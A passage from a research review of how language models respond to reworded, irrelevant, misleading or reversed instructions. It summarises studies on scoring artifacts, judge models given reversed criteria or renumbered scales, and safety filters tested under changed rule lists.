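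Nguyen infers that the models respond to the meaning of the instruction and have not memorised a template. The results from the paraphrase-only versions make that inference doubtful. These versions were about as steady under new phrasings as VWEN, but when asked whether two sentences meant the same, they usually rewrote the text. Between 71 and 74 percent of their outputs on this task contained no valid yes-or-no answer. Before this training, the model always gave a valid answer and was right 75 percent of the time.

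These versions still followed part of the instruction. When Nguyen asked for light and heavy paraphrases of the same sentence, they changed the sentence more for the heavy paraphrase, and the best of them separated the two levels more clearly than VWEN did. They followed the requested amount of change, which had varied in their training data, but ignored a change to the task, which had always been paraphrasing. A test that only reworded paraphrasing requests would not have shown that they ignored changes to the task.

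### How much of the movement comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how evaluators score answers. If some wordings lead a model to phrase correct answers in a way that a rigid scoring rule rejects, measured accuracy will vary even though the quality of the answers does not. They make the same criticism of likelihood scoring.

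One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each. The templates varied the wording of the instruction, the style of the option labels and the way of requesting an answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model instead compared each written response with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A carefully written rule could do as well as the judging model. For mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions found about as little variation.

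Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal effect on correctness, which holds for average accuracy but not for a user who needs the same answer to the same question. To check the judge, people marked responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27 percent of the questions, some templates led to a correct answer and others to an incorrect one. The share was 14 percent for Gemma on ARC-Challenge, where average accuracy had hardly moved, and 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Gains on some questions had largely cancelled out losses on others. The answers may be even less stable than these figures suggest, since a model can give several different wrong answers to the same question.

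In Choi's product-search experiment, the two scoring methods gave conflicting results about the effect of fine-tuning, even though over 99.8 percent of the generated outputs were valid labels. This limits one part of Hua and colleagues' argument but supports their more general claim that a finding about sensitivity can depend on the scoring method.

In this experiment, unlike the passage-ranking one, Choi's ten test instructions included the two used for training. Each trained model did best under its own training instruction, and that single high score widened the spread. When it is excluded, the two scoring methods give similar results for the model trained under the first instruction. The standard deviation of the other nine average accuracies fell from about 0.012 before training to about 0.008 after it under free generation, and from 0.014 to 0.008 under likelihood scoring. For the model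 trained under the other instruction, the methods still give opposite results. The standard deviation rose from 0.012 to 0.015 under free generation but fell from 0.013 to 0.011 under likelihood scoring. Choi gives no confidence intervals for this experiment, so the remaining difference could be chance.

Scoring matters far more in Lim and Lim's *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2026). They gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same multiple-choice questions with options labelled by number, letter or Roman numeral, and told the models to reply with only the label. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the required symbol exactly. Average accuracy on MMLU was 63.1 percent with numbers, 42.2 percent with letters and 32.6 percent with Roman numerals.

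Many of the errors were failures to use the permitted labels. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, 98.8 percent of outputs were permitted labels when the options had numbers, but only 51.2 percent with letters and 44.1 percent with Roman numerals. Llama 3.1 70B gave a permitted Roman numeral 10.6 percent of the time, but the figure rose to 83.0 percent when Lim and Lim also accepted ordinary numerals. The model was apparently writing "2" where the instruction called for "II". On MMLU, one of the Phi-3 models scored 63.6 percent with numbers and exactly zero with letters, where guessing would give 25 percent. The zero reflects the form of its answers much more than its knowledge.

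Changing the option labels is a remapping rather than a rewording. A model that picks the right option but writes the wrong symbol has understood the question but failed to follow the instruction. A judge that looks only for the right option would accept the answer, but software that expects a Roman numeral would reject it. The 30-point gap therefore matters for some uses, though it greatly overstates how often the labels changed which option the models chose. The gap was also far from universal. Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo 2 32B varied by only about one point across the three label styles on MMLU. Lim and Lim also compared five of the tuned models with their base versions, with and without worked examples. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five.

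Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, left the original instruction intact and added a phrase that should have made no difference, such as "without generating unrelated text". They tested three models trained on FLAN templates, replacing "unrelated" with synonyms and "text" with nouns common in those templates. When the nouns varied, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on MMLU, but the 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2 fell from 53.1 to 33.3 percent. FLAN-UL2 lost 1.2 points when the noun was "answers" and 35.1 when it was "questions".

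Suzuki and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, in which the models learned to associate particular words with particular tasks. The pattern across nouns supports this, since the grammar and the request stayed the same. But they too counted an output as correct only if it exactly matched the answer. With "questions", FLAN-UL2's accuracy was about 18 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so many of its outputs were probably not option labels. The added phrase disrupted the model, but the scores do not measure how often it would have chosen a different option.

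### Why equivalent prompts can give different outputs

Scoring cannot account for all of the variation, because the probabilities inside a model also change with the wording. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed how this happens. A model turns a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and transforms it layer by layer before predicting the next token. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the vectors for two equivalent prompts at some layer, then for a small difference between them

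$$\left|\log P(y\mid h_1)-\log P(y\mid h_0)\right| \;\lesssim\; \lVert\nabla_h \log P(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert$$

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the log-probability of token *y* responds to changes in the vector. The second factor is the distance between the two vectors. If the product of these factors were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give *y* nearly the same probability.

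Liu and Chu found that the distance grew as the prompts passed through the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, images of the same category instead moved closer together over most of the network's depth. They conclude that language models do not map equivalent prompts to one internal representation, so nothing in the computation forces the outputs to match.

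The inequality sets an upper limit, and a high limit allows different outputs without requiring them. It is also an approximation for nearby vectors and becomes unreliable at the large distances the researchers measured. They got more direct evidence by making the two vectors equal at a chosen layer, after which the measured sensitivity fell. They also found that the choice of template usually affected the models' raw scores for possible next tokens more than the choice of question did. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and several had never had instruction tuning, so the analysis explains why language models in general can be sensitive to wording but does not show what fine-tuning changes.

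### Kinds of edit, kinds of question and stronger models

Sensitivity differs greatly between edits, and a single figure does not show this. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned models from four families on three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. When a variant relabeled the options, they matched the reply to the original option, so "1" in place of "A" did not count as a change.

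| Edit | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Rewording had a modest effect, and changing how the options were presented had a much larger one. The figures for option order need some caution. Kamal and colleagues tracked the correct answer when they moved the options, but they do not explain how they matched the moved options for opinion questions, which have no correct answer. Paraphrases had more effect on opinion questions than on factual ones, so researchers who use a model's survey answers as evidence of its values, or as a substitute for human respondents, have particular reason to try several wordings.

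Models may also respond more consistently to rewording on tasks they do well. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, produced ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades had less variation in grades between versions, and a straight line fitted to the two quantities explained 70 percent of the variance. Part of this relationship, which Xie and colleagues call a scaling law, follows from the arithmetic. Grades cannot exceed 100, so an average near the top leaves little room for variation, and one very poor answer both lowers the average and increases the spread. Some variants also added ambiguity or unrelated background, so a different answer was not always a mistake.

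*Brittlebench* (March 2026) extends such tests to commercial models that were then among the leaders. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 0.4 points under paraphrasing, compared with about 6.5 under edits to individual words. Overall, commercial models had higher average scores on the benchmark than open ones but were about as susceptible to changed prompts. The small loss under paraphrasing suggests that ordinary rewording no longer greatly lowers the average score of a strong, broadly tuned model. It does not show how many individual answers changed, since new errors and new correct answers could again have cancelled out.

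## Removing, scrambling or replacing an instruction with an irrelevant one

Rewording tests cannot detect a model that ignores its instruction, so researchers have also removed the instruction, scrambled it or replaced it with an irrelevant one. If performance then falls, the model was using something in the original instruction. Steady performance is less clear evidence, because the model may ignore instructions or may infer the task from the rest of the prompt.

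### Learning a task under the wrong prompt

Webson and Pavlick used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds, with slots for the two sentences.

| Kind of template | Text added to the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Asks whether the first sentence justifies the second |
| Moderately misleading | Asks whether the second sentence paraphrases the first |
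| Extremely misleading | Asks whether the text is sports news |
| Irrelevant | A remark about cooking fish stock |
| Empty | None |

Most of Webson and Pavlick's experiments measured how fast a model learned inference under each template. They fine-tuned models with 235 million to 11 billion parameters on up to 256 labelled examples, and gave the much larger GPT-3 its examples in the prompt. The models from the T0 family had already been instruction-tuned on more than 60 datasets, none of which involved inference.

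Every model learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates slowed some models, but not consistently. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did worse with the extremely misleading ones, and the much smaller ALBERT did worse with the moderately misleading ones. Empty templates were usually the worst by far, so adding text helped even when it did not describe the task. Punctuation may explain part of this benefit. The irrelevant templates still put the second sentence in quotation marks followed by a question mark, and punctuation had a large effect in those templates but a much smaller one in the instructive templates.

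Without examples, only the T0 models did clearly better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter version was about as accurate with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, which had the broadest instruction tuning, did better on average with instructive templates than with any other kind. Yet it scored 78 percent when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7 percent. With an irrelevant complaint about grammatical inflections, T0++ scored 72 percent.

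The answer words mattered far more than the template. With 32 training examples and a good instructive template, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant this. Models learned slowly when the answers were arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog". T0 often learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper question answered with "cat" or "dog". The models were therefore sensitive to the meaning of at least some words. An irrelevant template also leaves some information about the task, since "yes" and "no" suggest that the second sentence is a claim to accept or reject.

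Webson and Pavlick concluded that these models do not use instructions as people do. In their experiments, the models often did about as well with an irrelevant or misleading instruction as with a proper one. But the conclusion also depends on the untested assumption that people who understand instructions do worse when the instruction is irrelevant, misleading or missing.

### What people do with the same prompts

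The two researchers later tested that assumption. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave 22 of the prompts, lightly edited, to people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They collected 597 responses and discarded 93 from people who finished implausibly fast. Each person saw a single test item before anything else, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items.

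When the prompt was the complaint about inflections, people gave the correct inference answer 79 percent of the time. T0++ and Flan-T5 scored 83 percent, GPT-4 75 percent and GPT-3.5 67 percent. Each model answered only 12 items with this prompt, so the best and worst models were two items apart. People did about as well with irrelevant prompts in general as with instructive ones, so the first premise fails for irrelevant prompts, though it holds for empty and misleading ones.

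Webson and colleagues suggest that people perform inference as a "default" task when they have no useful instruction. Given two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no", a person could sensibly guess that the task is to check whether one sentence supports the other. The experiment encouraged this guess by telling people that each paragraph contained a yes-no question and paying a bonus for every correct answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received a similar notice about a yes-no question. Both the people and these two models therefore had some instruction even when the prompt was irrelevant.

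A model's default task probably also depends on its training data. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated sentences into the most common variant of Pig Latin with 42 percent accuracy and into a rare variant with 23 percent. They gave the model explicit instructions, so their results don't show what it does without them, but a model that is better at familiar tasks may also default to them. Narrow fine-tuning could make one task the default, so a model trained on thousands of relevance judgments might still judge relevance when it receives only a query and a passage.

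For the misleading prompts, Webson and colleagues chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and inference had opposite answers. For example, one passage says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the prompt asks whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is "yes", but someone doing inference would say "no" because the sentence does not follow from the passage.

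Without this design, an answer often doesn't show which task the model performed. In the earlier study, one of the researchers checked 30 training pairs by hand and found that the second sentence followed from the first in 17 but paraphrased it in only one. If that pair was among the 17, the inference and paraphrase questions have the same answer on 14 of the 30 pairs. A model that always did inference would then appear to follow the paraphrase instruction almost half the time.

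People usually followed the misleading instructions. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its behaviour varied widely between prompts. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people never gave the inference answer, whereas GPT-4 gave it on all five items.

An irrelevant instruction *I* does not determine the correct answer *g*(*I*, *x*), so a careful reader and a model that never uses instructions may both give the default task's answer, *d*(*x*). If *I* specifies another task and *g*(*I*, *x*) ≠ *d*(*x*), only the careful reader changes the answer. Good performance with irrelevant text is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores instructions. Giving the default answer when the instruction requires a different one is much stronger evidence, provided that the model can do the requested task.

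Contradictory instructions can also reveal large differences between models. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina told models to choose an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions. On questions each model could normally answer, the smallest Qwen3.5 model still chose the correct option 71 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 0.5 to 4 percent of the time. The same reasoning applies to robots, for which *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) recommends a fluent wrong command over a blank one. It also applies to tests that removed the instructions from Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments.

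People can also learn a task that differs from their instruction. In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues had students answer 32 items and, after each one, told some of them whether their answer was correct for inference, regardless of the instruction. One student, whose instruction asked about paraphrases, quickly switched to inference. Of the students asked about grammar, one eventually worked out the real task and another never settled on a task. A model fine-tuned on labelled examples gets similar feedback, so learning inference under a misleading template does not by itself show that the model differs from a person. This weakens the earlier results from trained models more than the results without examples.

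All of these comparisons used natural language inference. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that people may default to this task more naturally than to tasks such as judging sentiment, so people might not do as well with irrelevant instructions on other tasks.

### Which parts of an instruction matter

The task in a multiple-choice question is especially obvious without an instruction. Lim and Lim removed the line that told models to pick the correct option and reply with only its label. Across 17 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.9 points when the options had numbers, 5.7 with letters and 10.8 with Roman numerals. Qwen2.5 7B lost only 1.2 points with numbers but 41.6 with Roman numerals. Since the questions and options were otherwise the same and scoring required an exact match, much of the larger loss probably came from how the model wrote its answers rather than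 from a failure to recognize the task.

Longer instructions also describe the input and explain what each label means. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, tested which of these details helped instruction tuning. They used Super-NaturalInstructions, in which every task has a written definition, and sorted the definitions' content into eight types. They then retrained the models with selected types deleted and tested them on 76 held-out tasks. Every prompt also contained two worked examples.

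| Definition used in training and testing | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Full definition | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| No definition | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Words in random order | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| Without the list of labels | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| Without the meanings of the labels | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| Without either | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| Without any description of the input | 64.7 | 64.9 |
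| Task category, domain, reasoning type and label list only | 59.3 | 73.4 |

*Scores on classification tasks in the experiments of Yin and colleagues. The measure, ROUGE-L, is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100. Choosing labels at random scores 53.4.*

Information about the labels mattered most. Without it, T5-XL did no better than with no definition at all. Removing descriptions of the input lowered T5-XL's score by almost six points on classification, though by only two points over all tasks. Yin and colleagues conclude that these descriptions are unnecessary, which fits T5-Large but is too strong for T5-XL. Shuffling the definition's words removed a little under half of its benefit for T5-XL.

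When a task used labels that had not appeared in training, removing the list of labels from the instruction lowered performance by 15.9 points. When the labels were familiar, removing the list had almost no effect on performance, but removing the labels' meanings lowered it by 13.2 points. A label such as "yes" can mean different things in different tasks, and the models apparently used this part of the instruction to tell which meaning applied.

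Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, cut the definitions down much further, keeping only the permitted outputs for classification tasks and deleting the definition entirely for most other tasks. In one task, the model had to choose which of two middle sentences made a story implausible, and the simplified definition contained only the labels "1" and "2". A T5 model with 770 million parameters learned almost as well from these simplified definitions as from the originals, although its prompts still included two worked examples.

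Much of the benefit of instruction tuning in this experiment came from learning to produce a permitted answer. With one training example per task, the share of valid answers on classification tasks rose from 27 to 97 percent. Accuracy rose from about 13 to 43 percent, close to the 42.6 percent expected from guessing at random among the permitted labels. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52 percent, so the model learned more than the list of possible answers. Kung and Peng also found that restricting T0 to permitted labels raised its accuracy from 34 to 51 percent without further training.

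The two studies differ on how much the rest of the definition matters. Removing the meanings of the labels lowered the score of Yin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model by almost ten points. In Kung and Peng's study, training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with the simplified definitions lowered its classification score by only 2.6 points. Model size alone cannot explain this, and the studies also used different measures and training settings. The last row of the table suggests a partial explanation, because giving the model a task's category, domain and labels was enough to match its performance with the full definition. Worked examples can supply similar information.

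Deleting part of an instruction before training shows whether a model needs that part to learn, but not whether a model trained on full definitions uses it. Yin and colleagues tested the latter by searching for phrases they could delete from the definitions after training without lowering performance. For T5-XL, the search kept only 41 percent of the definition's tokens, and the model's score on other examples of the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The search retained 80 percent of the label meanings but only about a third of the main input descriptions. Many of the shortened definitions were ungrammatical fragments. Choosing deletions by performance amounts to tuning the prompt, so the result shows that a good short version exists, not that any short version would work.

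Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a broadly tuned model, with simplified definitions and no further training. Its accuracy fell by only 3.4 points on classification, but its score on free-text tasks fell by 9.6 points, from 44.4 to 34.8. This would be expected if the inputs, labels and examples are usually enough to identify a classification task but not to determine what a free-text answer should contain.

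More recent models can also learn from damaged instructions. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on about 123,000 examples. In some runs they deleted, shuffled, replaced or misspelled words in every instruction. Qwen-2.5 7B scored 74.3 percent on MMLU whether it was trained on intact or damaged instructions. When the test instructions were damaged, it scored 68.9 percent after training on intact instructions and 69.2 percent after training on damaged ones. Alajrami and colleagues question whether a model has to understand an instruction completely to learn a task. But most of their edits changed only a quarter of the words, so a reader could often still recover the request. The model had also scored 74.3 percent before any tuning, so its MMLU scores are weak evidence of what it learned from either set of instructions.

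Task-specific fine-tuning can make the instruction almost irrelevant to performance. In *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to mark and label phrases in a text, such as people's names. They trained each model without an instruction, then tested it with no instruction, the normal instruction, the same words in random order, or an unrelated passage. With their main method, which put worked examples in the prompt, performance was similar in all four cases. This is unsurprising, because the examples and a fixed output format already specified the task, and the models had learned it without an instruction. The result doesn't show whether the models would have followed an instruction to do something else.

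### Nonsense in a familiar sentence pattern

Scrambling usually destroys both the meaning of a sentence and its grammatical pattern. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, changed the words but kept the pattern. In their opening example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" Both questions consist of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb, in that order.

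To study this systematically, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia. Each fact linked two names by a relation, such as a place and its country, and each relation had its own sentence pattern. The patterns were deliberately vague. The one for countries said only that the place had "a fundamental association with" the country, so no word revealed that the answer should be a country. The model could still learn this because the same pattern always accompanied such facts.

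They then tested each relation with edited sentences. The antonym version replaced words with their opposites, and the nonsense version used random words of the same parts of speech. Only the paraphrase changed the sentence pattern. They also combined each pair of names with sentences from a different relation, but still counted the original second name as correct.

| Version | Example, where X is the first name | Usual relation | Different relation |
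|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | The same claim in a different sentence pattern | 0.84 | 0.50 |

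*Accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned OLMo-2 after this fine-tuning, as measured by Shaib and colleagues.*

The Paris example was not typical. At all three sizes, the instruction-tuned models gave the expected answer to 90 to 93 percent of the antonym versions but only 13 to 24 percent of the nonsense ones, so a familiar sequence of parts of speech was not enough by itself to produce that answer.

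Shaib and colleagues take the antonym results as evidence that sentence structure can override meaning. The example in the table only weakly supports this, because to "lack a superficial detachment" is, if anything, to be connected. The edited sentence is odd but doesn't clearly call for a different answer, so an unchanged answer isn't necessarily a sign of over-insensitivity.

The drop with sentences from another relation can also be read in two ways. When a sentence about Catalonia used the pattern for what kind of thing something is, one model answered "province" instead of "Spain". This was scored as an error, but in training the correct answer to that pattern had always been a kind of thing. The model had learned to treat the sentence as a signal for what to supply, much as a user might intend an instruction to work. However, the signal was tied to particular sentences. When a paraphrase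 expressed the same vague claim in another pattern, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.53.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not fine-tuned, using sentiment questions from the FLAN collection. For each question, they grouped the templates by whether the model had answered correctly, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 with the templates that had worked before and 0.48 with those that had failed. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both. Some difference was likely anyway, because a template that has failed will often fail again after a small rewording. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FLAN.

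Some antonym versions of the sentiment questions had a definite new answer. One asked what the attitude of a social media post was not. Given a positive post, GPT-4o-mini replied that the attitude was positive.

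## Reversing what an instruction asks for

Reversals and remappings test directly for over-insensitivity. In an early test of this kind, Jang, Ye and Seo (*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, 2022) changed prompts for a correct answer into prompts for an incorrect one, and larger models did worse on the changed prompts. In a similar 2026 test by Farajidizaji and Raina, larger models did better, and the 27-billion-parameter model almost always complied.

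Asking a model to pick a wrong option is a simple reversal. Newer tests change grading criteria, safety rules, search requests and robot commands, and recent models still fail many of these tests.

### Judges given the opposite criterion

HealthBench is a set of health conversations, each with criteria that clinicians wrote for grading an answer. A judge model receives the conversation, an answer and a criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the criterion for 1,000 of these conversations and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The judge changed its verdict on only 16.8 percent of answers written by Google's Gemma and 32.2 percent of those written by Meta's Llama 3.1.

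Bagaria and colleagues used the released version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with broad instruction tuning, as the judge. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers inspected these by hand but do not report how many they rejected, so the error rate among the reversals is unknown.

| Verdicts under the original and reversed criteria | Answers by Gemma | Answers by Llama |
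|---|---|---|
| Changed | 168 | 322 |
| "Met" both times | 8 | 31 |
| "Not met" both times | 824 | 646 |

Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "not met", while verdicts that began as "met" usually changed. The published counts do not show how many changes went in each direction, but they do set limits. For Gemma's answers, the judge changed at least 84 percent of the verdicts that began as "met" and at most 13 percent of those that began as "not met". For Llama's answers, it changed at least 69 percent of the first kind and at most 28 percent of the second. A judge whose verdicts did not depend on the criterion would have kept both kinds.

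This pattern may arise because the judge tends to answer "not met" whatever the criterion. It may also arise because some of the reversed criteria were not exact opposites of the originals. Suppose the original criterion is that the answer recommends calling an ambulance, and the reversed one is that it advises against calling one. An answer that never mentions ambulances meets neither, so the judge is right to answer "not met" both times. The exact opposite would be that the answer does not recommend calling an ambulance. Without a count of such cases, we can't assume that the 83.2 percent of verdicts on Gemma's answers that stayed the same are all errors.

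The judge was also often wrong about ordinary criteria. In a second experiment, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge accepted 59 percent of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40 percent of those meant to violate it. It got both right in 37.7 percent of pairs and both wrong in 17.8 percent. Some of Mistral's answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but a judge that separates good and bad answers this poorly will often misapply a reversed criterion too. The researchers also let the models' output vary randomly and did not repeat any prompt unchanged, so chance may explain some of the changed verdicts.

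### Renumbered rating scales

Repeating the original prompt shows how often a judge answers the same prompt differently. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, a test of rating scales. Their remapping kept the criteria and changed only the numbers, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor".

To compare the two ratings, they converted each reversed score *s* back to the original scale:

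$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s$$

They then calculated how often the converted score exactly matched the original one, and subtracted this from how often two runs with the original scale matched:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{renumbered}}$$

A positive Δ means that renumbering caused more disagreement than repetition alone. The table gives results for six of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that the judges rated for coherence, relevance and consistency with the source text.

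| Judge | Agreement after renumbering | Agreement on repetition | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.901 | 0.249 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.755 | 0.796 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.027 |

*Results from Kim and colleagues, who rounded each figure separately.*

Gemma almost always repeated its own scores when the scale stayed the same, so the renumbering must have caused most of its disagreements. GPT-5.4 disagreed with itself on nearly 14 percent of ratings even when the scale stayed the same, although the researchers had set all the judges to choose the most probable output. Without this baseline, the two models would look about equally good at handling the new scale.

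Across seven judges and five benchmarks, Δ was positive in 34 of the 35 pairings and zero in the other. In 30 pairings it exceeded 0.02, the margin Kim and colleagues treat as practically important, and in 25 of those the 95 percent confidence interval also lay above zero. The largest value was 0.333, for Gemma on a benchmark with a ten-point scale, where exact matches are harder. All seven judges were broadly tuned models with no special training for grading.

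The numbers measurably influenced the judges, but the judges mostly followed the new scale. On SummEval, the rankings of systems under the two scales were similar, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. If a judge had ignored the new scale, it would have kept writing the old numbers, and the best summarisation systems would have come out worst after conversion. On another benchmark, BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's correlation was only 0.29. Exact agreement also treats a one-point difference the same as a complete inversion, so Δ doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

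The baseline has its own weakness, because judges may be less consistent on an unfamiliar scale even if they interpret it correctly. Kim and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval. The model's repeated ratings agreed 90.2 percent of the time on the original scale and 86.6 percent on the reversed one, but ratings agreed only 65.0 percent of the time between the two scales. Inconsistency on the new scale therefore explains little of the gap.

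Δ also varied by criterion. Six of the seven judges had their smallest Δ when rating whether a summary was consistent with its source, and their largest when rating coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, had its largest Δ for consistency. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that criteria are more robust when a judge can check them against something external, such as the source text.

### Safety filters with a rule taken out

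In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether a safety filter stops enforcing a rule that its operator deletes. Each test item contains a message and a list of up to 91 rules, with an average of 13.8. When a message broke one or more rules, they deleted only those rules, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a broadly tuned model, switched to "safe" on 64 percent of these items, or 82 percent when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned specifically to apply user-supplied rules, did so on only 36 percent.

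When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules, all three models labelled almost everything safe. DynaGuard therefore rarely called a message unsafe without some rules in the prompt, but those rules did not have to include the one the message broke. It may have applied one of the other rules too broadly. Some of the other rules may also have covered the message, in which case "unsafe" was still correct and the expected label, "safe", was wrong.

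The figure for Qwen3-4B without reasoning needs more caution. Li and colleagues measure the share of verdicts that correctly flip to "safe", but do not make clear whether this includes messages that a model had called safe from the start. If it does, a model that rarely flags anything would score well without responding to the deletion. Qwen3-4B's accuracy and F1 score with the full list imply that it correctly flagged only about 7 percent of all items, compared with about 21 percent for the reasoning version and about 18 percent for DynaGuard. The gap between 82 and 36 percent is therefore more reliable evidence than the gap between 64 and 36.

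Li and colleagues conclude that specialised fine-tuning had eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about rules. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the models they compared differ in size and they didn't test DynaGuard-8B before its specialised training. DynaGuard was also over-sensitive to the order of the rules. On a second test set, reordering them lowered its accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 percent, although the order didn't affect which verdicts were correct.

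### One image under several policies

Deleting a rule changes the verdict in only one direction. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark in which one policy may permit an image that another forbids. For example, a medical education policy might allow nudity in a medical context, while a family products policy forbids all nudity. The benchmark has 265 images and 2,000 items, and all but three of the images are acceptable under some policies and unacceptable under others. Every prompt contains seven policies, one for each risk category, and an image is unsafe if it breaks any of them.

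To label the items, three models described specific features of each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon. A majority vote settled disagreements, and a program then applied the policies to the features. People who judged a sample of the items without seeing the labels agreed with 88 to 90 percent of the labels. In a separate check of label quality, 95 percent of the items passed.

The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of prompts with the same image and risk category but different correct answers. A pair counts only if the model answers both prompts correctly:

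$$\text{PSS}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{groups } g}\;\frac{\text{pairs in } g \text{ with both answers correct}}{\text{all pairs in } g}$$

A group contains all the prompts for one image and one risk category. The score is stricter than a flip rate, since a model gets no credit for changing from one wrong answer to another. A model that always gives the same verdict scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25 percent.

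| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B (safety filter) | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (safety filter) | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
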